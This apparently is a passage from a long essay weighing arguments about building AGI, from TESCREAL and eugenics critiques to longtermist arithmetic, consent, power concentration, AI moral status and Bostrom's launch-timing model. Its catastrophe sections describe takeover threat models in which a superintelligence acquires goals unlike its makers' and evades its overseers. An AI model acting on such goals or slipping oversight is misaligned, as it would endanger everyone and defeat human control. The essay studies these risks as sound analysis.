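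Andreessen, who has put "AI accelerationist" in his Twitter profile, makes a more ordinary argument. In a 2023 manifesto, he wrote that AI could prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, and that letting people die by delaying it is "a form of murder". This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, since the people he wants to save are alive now or soon will be, although *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls it a longtermist obligation. Its weakness is that it counts the lives AI might save but not the deaths it might cause. It also supports AGI only if narrower systems can't prevent the same deaths, and a car doesn't need general intelligence to brake in time.

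*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats effective accelerationism and transhumanism as expressions of the same belief, that technology is better than every other way of solving problems. That description fits Andreessen better than the acronym TESCREAL does, because TESCREAL groups him with effective altruists who fund mosquito nets, and he has little in common with them.

### Profit, rivalry and curiosity

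Torres concedes that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but regards ideology as an equally essential part of the explanation. One way to test this is to look for companies that pursue AGI without close ties to the seven movements. The Chinese company Alibaba announced in 2025 that AGI was its main objective. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he pursues AGI out of curiosity. Mark Zuckerberg mocked people who talk about creating "one true AI", then set up a superintelligence laboratory at Meta a year later as competitors pulled ahead.

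Rivalry can keep people racing to build AGI even when each of them would rather not. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises the assumption that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. It argues that this assumption makes AGI seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Altman reasoned this way in May 2015, seven months before OpenAI was founded, when he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

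Curiosity also motivates some researchers. When Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he kept doing his research despite expecting governments to misuse it, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Ideology is most useful for explaining who started the race to build AGI. In 2010 hardly any investors expected to make money from it, and those who funded it anyway were disproportionately people who already believed it would change everything. By 2026 the prospect of profit was enough to attract people with no interest in the singularity, so the race would probably continue even if every transhumanist resigned.

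### How many AI researchers hold these views?

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether they are transhumanists, longtermists or followers of any other ideology in the TESCREAL bundle. Brennan says many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies, but gives no figures. Gebru and Torres don't claim that most AI researchers believe in them. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes their view that these ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone involved subscribes to them.

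In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. The idea is one of Bostrom's best known and is familiar on LessWrong. The sample was small and the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many AI experts have read little of what these movements write. The argument from motive could still hold, because it concerns the few people who decide what a company builds.

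### The argument from descent

Francis Galton and his followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. In the United States, eugenic laws led doctors to sterilise more than 60,000 people, many of them by force. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. In the second wave, which followed advances in genetic engineering, supporters hoped to improve people within a single generation and by their own choice.

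Julian Huxley links eugenics to transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also find the attitudes of eugenics in the newer movements. In 1996 Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list a message claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, though Torres complains that he didn't withdraw the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism once tested a scoring system for members of its community that deducted points for an IQ below 120.

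Some of the evidence is weaker in context. Gebru and Torres note that a 2002 paper by Bostrom lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones, among the existential risks. Bostrom added in the same passage that IQ scores had been rising, and that evolution is too slow for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it.

This history is an objection to AGI only if the goal of AGI descends from eugenics and a goal with that ancestry is suspect. The first premise is true of part of the field. Gebru says she was surprised to find the link so "direct" when she read that Goertzel wanted to create "transhuman AGI". But Alan Turing was writing about thinking machines in 1950, and the Dartmouth proposal followed in 1955, before Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and decades before anyone organised a transhumanist movement.

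The second premise would condemn far too much. Galton developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression partly to study heredity, and cancer researchers use them every day. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but that is no reason to reject wildlife conservation. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces what Gebru and Torres say about secular visions of paradise to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century, and that origin doesn't refute their criticism either.

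The history of eugenics is more useful as a guide to what might still be wrong. Eugenicists forced people to take part, treated some human beings as worth less than others, and claimed to know much more about heredity than they did. A company could also treat some people as worth less if it judged people's worth by their intelligence. Lewis Terman, who created the most influential American IQ test, was a eugenicist, and the ten-ability definition of AGI draws on a century of similar testing. But Hendrycks and colleagues use the tests to score machines, which involves no judgement about who should have children.

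### The argument from motive

The argument from motive has three premises:

1. The people who control AGI companies want a future in which enhanced or digital beings replace humanity as we know it.
2. Most people would refuse that future if anyone asked them.
3. AGI would let those in control bring it about anyway.

If all three are true, most people have good reason to oppose these companies, and that reason does not depend on anything Julian Huxley said or did.

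The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Altman joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that hopes to preserve people's brains for later uploading to a computer. He also invested $180 million in a company that aims to lengthen human life. Musk founded Neuralink to connect brains with AI. Musk says Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life. The Center for Genetics and Society reports Torres's later and stronger charge that the vision behind AGI rests on "human extinctionist preferences". The charge may fit Page, if Musk's account is accurate, and it fits effective accelerationists who don't mind whether the future is biological. But wanting to live longer is not a preference for human extinction, and in its November statement OpenAI put human control ahead of building superintelligence.

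As for the second premise, the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 whether they would want medical treatment that let them live to 120 or beyond, and 56% said no. Someone who would refuse the treatment might still be happy for her neighbour to have it. Longer life can be optional, so a builder doesn't threaten anyone merely by wanting it, but individuals couldn't opt out if machines replaced humanity.

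The argument is therefore strongest against a small number of people with an extreme aim, and it supports keeping AGI out of their hands. It doesn't establish whether a government, or a company whose leaders want only to cure diseases and make money, should build AGI.

### Astronomical waste

Torres thinks longtermism makes such motives dangerous because it can justify almost any sacrifice today. The reasoning goes back to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", published in 2003, which estimates how many lives humanity loses by not yet having settled the stars:

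1. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of one star to perform about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.
4. Each star could therefore support 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster could support 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸.
5. If each mind lives for a hundred years, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

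Even without simulated minds, every second of delay would mean about 30 trillion fewer lives if ten billion ordinary people lived around each star.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of that time, whereas extinction would waste all of it. For someone who wants to maximise total happiness, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

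By the same arithmetic, the interests of future people can also outweigh the needs of people alive today. Torres cites Bostrom's later estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ future digital people and compares it with the 1.3 billion people in poverty. If a project raised the chance of that future by only 1 in 10⁴⁸, it would add 10⁵⁸ ÷ 10⁴⁸ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, expected lives, which is more than the number of people now living. A donor who cared only about this total would fund the project before ending poverty. Torres asks what would then be "off the table", since the same calculation could seem to justify harming people as well as neglecting them.

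Critics reject the reasoning at several points. Many philosophers deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss, because nobody exists to suffer it. Jan Narveson said we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Brennan objects that common-sense views about climate change already depend on caring about people who don't exist yet. But someone can care about the people who will live in 2100 without thinking there should be more of them.

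A second objection is that nobody can tell whether a project raises the chance of a galactic civilisation by 1 in 10⁴⁸ or lowers it by the same amount. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers themselves treat such cases as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI usually think the danger is large and near. That is a fair defence of those people, but it gives up the part of the argument that needed the figure of 10⁵⁸.

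The philosopher David Thorstad disputes how large the future is likely to be. If humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive for about six centuries, far too little time to fill a supercluster. The future can be astronomically large only if the risk falls very low and stays there. Some longtermists hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would achieve this, while others think that building one is the greatest risk of all. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* finds longtermism used both as a reason to pursue AGI and as a reason to criticise it.

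Finally, most people think there are things nobody may do to an innocent person, even if doing them would produce more good overall. Brennan says effective altruists agree in practice and talk about "getting off the crazy train", or refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, though they struggle to explain why they stop where they do. Brennan also points out that large funders in the movement support causes such as global health alongside work on the far future, and that well-fed, educated people are better able to deal with future dangers.

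In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and whether he would keep taking it. Bankman-Fried broadly said yes. His cryptocurrency exchange collapsed later that year, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Effective altruists condemned what he did, as Brennan says, and nobody has shown that his philosophy caused it. Still, Torres is right to worry about a powerful person who is willing to gamble the whole world.

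Brennan's last reply is that Torres would demand bigger sacrifices than any longtermist, since Torres once called for people to slow or completely halt technological innovation. Before modern technology, about half of all children died before the age of 15, and today 96% survive to that age. That improvement is a good reason to reject a general halt. But a critic of AGI can still support vaccines and solar panels, and Gebru and Torres's paper recommends building well-scoped systems, which are made for a stated task and can be tested against it.

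### The argument from effect

The argument from effect starts from harm that is already happening. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say companies pursuing AGI build systems nobody can test properly, use huge amounts of energy and data, avoid responsibility by describing their products as though they were people, and present themselves as protectors of humanity. They think much of the harm falls on marginalised people. They say this happens because the builders' values direct attention away from those people and towards a distant utopia or apocalypse.

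Building AGI can cause real harm even if critics are wrong to blame the builders' values. When Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods complained about the air pollution. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but a company that only wanted to get cheap electricity sooner than its competitors could have done the same. If that was xAI's motive, enforcing pollution limits would clean the air, but replacing Musk with someone who had never heard of longtermism would not.

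Values make a clearer difference when a company decides what counts as safety. A team that cares most about extinction will test whether a model helps people make biological weapons or evades its overseers. Another team might first check whether the model gives worse medical advice to people who write in Swahili. Both tests are worth doing, but money and staff are limited, and the people who choose between the tests rarely depend on the second. Some AI ethics researchers quoted in *Views on AI aren't binary* suspect that rich people focus on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them.

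This version of the argument requires only that a small group of builders have different priorities from the people affected, regardless of any history of eugenics or secret wish to replace humanity. That is close to Pope Leo's complaint about a morality "determined by a few". The argument becomes more serious as AI improves, because a company's choices about a system that does most people's work would affect far more of their lives than its choices about a chatbot. But the builders have an obvious response, which is to let other people help set the priorities and to accept limits they didn't choose.

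## Would building AGI be wrong even if it worked?

Some critics would still object if a company let outsiders help set its priorities and then built an AGI that did everything the company promised. They object to who decided to build it, who would control it, what people would stop doing for themselves, or what the machine might suffer. Others expect the machine to work so well that nobody could stop it. All of these critics have to answer people who think AGI could save billions of lives.

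### Nobody asked the public

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, among the signatories. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the institute's newsletter.

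The demand for public buy-in rests on an argument that also applies to AGI:

1. AGI would transform nearly everyone's life and expose them to serious risks.
2. Nobody should impose such a change on people without their agreement.
3. The companies building AGI don't have that agreement.
4. So they shouldn't build it, at least until they do.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger would refuse. Unlike the driver, the companies have not asked the people they are putting at risk.

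The institute published a poll with the statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which makes it the closer match to AGI. "Superhuman AI" would far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

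| What developers should do | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 17% | 30% |
| Build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Build it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The institute overstates its case by treating the 5% as the only supporters of the status quo. Other respondents would let companies build these systems through normal business processes, which is arguably the status quo. Bryson Gillette gives inconsistent figures for the two groups combined, the higher of which is 17% for expert-level AI.

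The wording may also have alarmed people. Before answering about superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But they also read about enormous benefits, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI. No risk scored that high as a reason against. Among the respondents who knew most about current AI, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least, so ignorance doesn't explain the caution either.

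The poll is good evidence that Americans haven't agreed to AGI, but it is harder to say what would count as agreement. Informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto. If everyone on Earth had a veto over AGI, nobody could build it, and the same rule would have stopped most railways. Häggström takes this problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

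A defender of the companies could reply that nobody voted for the internet either. But the internet spread over decades, and governments could regulate it as they learned what it did. If AGI spreads that slowly, ordinary lawmaking may provide enough consent. If one launch could settle the future for everyone, people would have no later chance to object, so the case for asking them first is much stronger. In either case, a vote could remove most of this objection, though people who voted no could still raise it.

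### Power without other people

Dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to turn up, and any of these groups can bring down a regime by refusing. Someone who controlled an AGI, along with enough robots and weapons, might not need them. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 63% of respondents called a massive concentration of wealth and power a good reason not to build expert-level AI.

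If owning AGI gave someone power over everyone else, the owner's kindness would not solve the problem. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master never beats him, because the master could do so at any moment. In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", but people who had to rely on that promise would be unfree in the same way, even if OpenAI kept it.

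Whether one owner could get so far ahead depends on how progress happens. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that when progress is steady, a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. But if one laboratory's AI starts improving itself rapidly, that laboratory could soon be effectively many years ahead.

The best reply is that competition will prevent this. Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Rivals with similar machines could restrain one another but wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else, just as medieval barons kept each other in check while their peasants had little say.

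Democratic governments could take control of AGI instead, but they already have armies, and Bostrom lists AI-assisted coups among the dangers of moving development into the military. The objection is therefore strongest against an AGI that one organisation controls, and much weaker if several institutions have to agree before anyone can use it for force. Those checks would have to be designed before the AGI exists.

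### Handing over judgement

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks, including making some decisions, even if they can. At MIT in the 1960s, he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning a user's statements into questions. He was dismayed when his secretary, who had watched him work on it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately, and when some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients.

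Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living a human life among other people. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, so it should not judge people however much law it knew.

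McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and replied that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. That is a good answer for a patient who can stop whenever she likes, but it is less convincing for a defendant, who can't leave and may reasonably want to be judged by someone who knows what prison would mean. However, a legislature could reserve the courts for human judges and let AGI do everything else. Weizenbaum's objection also applies to a simple program that scores prisoners for parole, so it isn't specific to AGI.

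*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control that is specific to machines able to replace people almost everywhere. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Suppose a company replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and a ministry follows AI advice because it is better. Each step is sensible, but the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to listen to its citizens, as often happens in countries that live on oil revenue. The companies can also use their profits to lobby for more automation. People could keep the vote and still lose nearly all their influence, even if no machine rebelled and nobody planned it.

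Weizenbaum would condemn some of these steps individually. Kulveit and colleagues can accept each step and still object to the combined result, so their argument is harder to answer by reserving certain jobs for humans.

Anyone who aims at AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it is aiming at roughly a world where almost everyone is economically unnecessary. Nobody knows how well votes and laws would keep protecting people in that world. An optimist might say that people could live off shares in the AI companies and use AI advisers to defend their interests. But shares are worth something only while a government enforces property rights, and that government would no longer need the shareholders' work. The optimist can also point to the pensions democracies pay to people who have stopped working. These show that economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people, although pensioners have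 the advantage that every worker expects to become one.

### Making minds

An AGI might itself be someone whom people could wrong. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued, partly with Mara Garza, against making machines whose moral status is unclear:

1. Developers may soon build machines about which well-informed people disagree, some thinking them conscious persons and others thinking them empty.
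2. If people treat these machines as tools and they are persons, people will do something like keeping slaves.
3. If people treat them as persons and they are empty, people will sacrifice human interests for nothing. A rescuer might save two machines from a fire and leave a child.
4. Developers can avoid both mistakes by not building such machines.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries most that AI systems could suffer. In 2021 he proposed a worldwide moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. A company can copy software cheaply, so a mistake that made one system miserable could make millions miserable. Klotz (2026) adds in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the makers would owe these beings more than they owe strangers, because the makers created them without their consent and shaped their minds. Klotz bases this on Schwitzgebel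 and Garza's comparison with parenthood.

The definition of AGI doesn't require consciousness. A machine could do everything an accountant does and feel nothing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson concludes that people should build only machines to which they owe nothing. But to follow her advice, a developer has to know how to leave consciousness out, and scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious.

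Artificial minds might also enjoy their lives. Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't rule out creating machines that are clearly persons, as long as their makers are prepared to give them a person's rights. But a company that gave them those rights couldn't own them, or sell their labour without their agreement, so it would lose most of its commercial reason for building them.

People raise tens of billions of chickens a year, many in miserable conditions, even though there is less doubt that chickens can suffer than that an AGI could. A society that accepts this may not give up AGI to protect beings that might feel nothing. But the comparison is as good a reason to treat chickens better as it is to ignore Schwitzgebel's objection.

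### The risk of killing everyone

The argument from catastrophe concerns a machine that works in the sense of being extremely capable, but doesn't want what its makers want. Häggström's version goes roughly like this:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at the skills needed to take over the world.
2. Developers could do this in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless developers make sure that its goals match theirs, it may have different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.
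4. So if developers keep making AI more capable without solving that problem, they risk ending humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards a model for behaving well, but developers can't tell from this what the model has come to want. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence could likewise end up wanting something that its training never aimed at. It would then use the world's resources for that purpose, killing everyone without any particular hatred of them, so engineers couldn't learn from the failure as they usually do.

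They object to superintelligence, but they want to stop well short of it because a machine as good as the best human researchers could help to build its own successors. Bostrom points out in a footnote that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. For people alive now, though, that amounts to rejecting the goal altogether.

Dario Amodei replies in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström fairly answers in *Full speed ahead!* that if Amodei's experience shows where the argument fails, he should point out where. Experience so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra behaved well in OpenAI's hacking test, but OpenAI designed that test only after the Hugging Face break-in. Training seems to change what models do without guaranteeing it, but that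 is far from showing that everyone will die.

A critic can object to building AGI without being certain of disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to every new model separately. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98³⁵). Even a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to strange conclusions elsewhere, as it does with the galaxies of future people in Bostrom's earlier work.

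### Is general intelligence good for a species?

Klotz objects to AGI even if it does what people want. He thinks AI developers assume that general intelligence is enormously valuable, and he doesn't think evolution supports that assumption. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small and to eat many kinds of food, and paleontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped. One study found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans have invented nuclear weapons and could engineer a pandemic. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven, that it may be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it, and that an obedient AGI could have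 the same problem.

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair. They are a group of species, and none of those alive today is anything like 450 million years old. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so *Homo sapiens* is still young, and it is the only species of its kind that Klotz can examine. The mass extinctions are weak evidence, because none of their victims could have seen an asteroid coming. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Klotz admits that intelligence might prevent an extinction, and calls this the most compelling objection to his view. He replies that people have so far created such dangers faster than they have learned to control them.

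Intelligence may also not be the only trait that endangers those who have it. Klotz mentions that cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, but not that the oxygen was poisonous to much of the life of the time and may have helped bring on a severe ice age.

Klotz could be right about evolution without undermining the usual reason for wanting AGI, which is to cure diseases rather than to help the species last longer. A cure for Alzheimer's would be worth having whatever happens in a million years. Klotz says he isn't deriving values from evolution, only removing a factual premise from the case for AGI, but few supporters of AGI rely on that premise.

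His paper also makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on the fossils. Someone who can solve almost any problem can work out how to make a weapon. An AGI that obeyed its users would help some of them do terrible things, so solving Yudkowsky and Soares's problem wouldn't solve this one. This risk is a reason to restrict who can use AGI and for what, and a reason not to build it if nobody can make the restrictions work.

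### What AGI might be worth

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is probably the best-known case for building AGI, although he prefers the term "powerful AI". He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works many times faster than a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicts it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years, including the prevention or cure of most cancers and infectious diseases.

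Amodei predicts a decade of rapid progress rather than a week because he thinks intelligence can't speed up everything. Cells grow at their own speed, experiments need equipment, and clinical trials take time. He also hopes for progress on mental illness and poverty, but he is less confident that AI can overcome corruption and bad government. If he is even partly right, critics of AGI have to account for the many people who would die because of a long delay.

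Bostrom does count them. He compares AGI with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. His simplest model considers only people who are alive now. Suppose they have *L* years left on average without superintelligence and *M* years with it, and that launching it carries a chance *p* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if:

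(1 − *p*) × *M* > *L*, which means *p* < 1 − *L*/*M*

Bostrom sets *L* at 40 years, the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). For *M*, he assumes that superintelligence will stop ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which makes *M* roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). The limit on *p* is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

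The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. The first two rows of the table use Bostrom's own figures, and the rest put other assumptions into the same formula.

| What a successful launch would give people | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% |
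| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 25% |

These limits are still far above Aaronson's 2%, partly because the formula values every year of life equally, which most people don't. As Bostrom says, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. When he allows for this in a later model, using a typical figure from health economics, launching immediately is the best choice in fewer cases.

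The formula also compares launching now with never launching, although developers could wait and make the machine safer. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk of launching is 20%, another year of safety work is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 18%. In most of Bostrom's models, the best choice is to wait for months or a few years. He advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. If medicine found a way to slow ageing without AGI, fewer people would die during the wait, and he accepts that a delay of 50 years might then make sense.

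### Future people and consent

Bostrom's result changes if people who don't exist yet count as much as those who do. Häggström cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each lives for 70 years, they will have 7 × 10¹⁷ years of life between them. Giving 1,400 years to each of the eight billion people alive today would add only about 10¹³ years. By this count, a delay that reduced the risk of extinction by just 1 in 60,000 would be worth it, even if everyone now alive grew old and died as usual. Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in "Astronomical Waste", where he put safety far ahead of speed.

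Many people reject both calculations because they don't think anyone has a duty to create as many people as possible, but they would still be horrified by human extinction. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic says almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive lived happily to the end. Another commenter replies that people act as if they care little about the distant future, since they are having fewer children and still burning fossil fuels. But someone can care too little about the climate and still not want to be in the last generation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

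In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom says he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, and regards doing so as one part of a more complicated view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means nobody should quote 97% as the risk humanity ought to accept.

Consent limits what people may do with the formula's answer, though it doesn't change the calculation. A surgeon who is sure an operation would lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient, who may refuse. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that agreement from a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum.

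AGI would also affect eight billion people who want different things. Suppose it would either kill everyone or add 20 years to each person's life. An 80-year-old with 8 years left would live longer on average if the risk of death were below 71%, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would need it to be below 25%. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and he thinks this favours shorter delays if society gives priority to the worst off. But launching early for their benefit would expose everyone else to the same risk.

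A ban also affects people without their consent. Someone dying of cancer might ask what right voters in other countries have to delay her cure. Her complaint is serious, but it differs from the 20-year-old's because she would die of her illness, whereas a failed launch would kill him. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. Anyone who rejects that distinction will find Bostrom's comparison much more persuasive.

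### If someone else will build it anyway

AI companies often answer all these objections by saying that someone else will build AGI if they don't. Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly, so George may well reduce the harm by accepting. Williams argued that this doesn't settle what George should do, because he would be the one developing the weapons.

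An AI company has a decent excuse for building AGI if its rivals would otherwise build it about as soon and less safely, and if its own work doesn't make them hurry. The last condition is the hardest to meet. OpenAI was founded partly so that Google wouldn't build AGI first, and it became one of the companies that others now race against.

The excuse also fails against some objections even when all three conditions hold. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everyone dies whichever company wins, so it doesn't help that the winner was careful. A company that takes away people's say in their future can't justify this by saying a rival would have done the same, just as a burglar can't justify a theft by saying another burglar was on his way. At most, the company can say that it left people no worse off than they would have been otherwise.

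The reply is about what one company should do when it can't stop the others. Governments can stop the companies in their own countries and negotiate with other governments. Bostrom warns that development could then move to less scrupulous countries or continue in secret, and that enforcing a ban could require dangerous surveillance powers. Ord is more hopeful about an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence. He expects the danger to become easier to see as systems approach that level, because people can look at what existing machines do instead of imagining future ones.

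Weizenbaum called the belief that technology is inevitable "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". When every company says that the others would build AGI anyway, they all give each other an excuse to build it. A company that sincerely believes it has no choice should want to have a choice, and should support an enforceable agreement that requires its rivals to stop too.

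## Do the technical objections still stand?

Critics who object to AGI on moral grounds mostly assume that it can be built. Since the 1960s, other critics have denied this, or at least denied that the methods of their day could do it. Most made predictions that can now be checked against the AI systems of 2026.

### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of the time applied explicit rules to explicit facts, and Dreyfus argued that human skill couldn't work that way:

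1. To apply a rule, someone has to recognise what kind of situation they are in and which facts about it matter.
2. If recognising this takes more rules, someone also has to recognise when those rules apply, and so on without end.
3. People escape this regress because they have practical know-how, which comes from having a body, needs and a place in a culture.
4. So a program that has only rules will fail at ordinary skills, however many rules its programmers add.

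A waiter told to clear the plates when customers finish eating still has to recognize that one customer has given up on her meal and another has only gone to take a phone call. His employer could add a rule about phone calls, but there will always be another case that the rules don't cover.

Dreyfus was largely right to expect that rule-based programs would do well in closed worlds, such as simple games, but stall on language and common sense. Starting in 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project wrote down millions of common-sense facts and rules for a computer to use, but it never produced anything close to general intelligence.

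Language models learn from examples instead of rules that programmers wrote. By about 2020 they had largely mastered one classic test of common sense, which involves working out that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had written in the 1980s that neural networks were more promising than rules, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the brain's structure and some human needs. That doubt now looks too strong, since chatbots without bodies usually grasp what matters in a conversation. Dreyfus's view has held up better for physical skills. Yann LeCun, for example, has complained that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions.

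### Gopnik on trade-offs between abilities

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is a single general intelligence that a machine could have. She thinks minds have several abilities that conflict with one another, especially exploring new possibilities and efficiently using what one already knows. In her 2014 experiment with Christopher Lucas and colleagues, people saw evidence that a toy machine lit up only when two particular blocks were on it together. Four- and five-year-olds applied this idea to new blocks more readily than adults, who tended to assume that one block would be enough. The adults' experience of how machines usually work had made them worse at this task.

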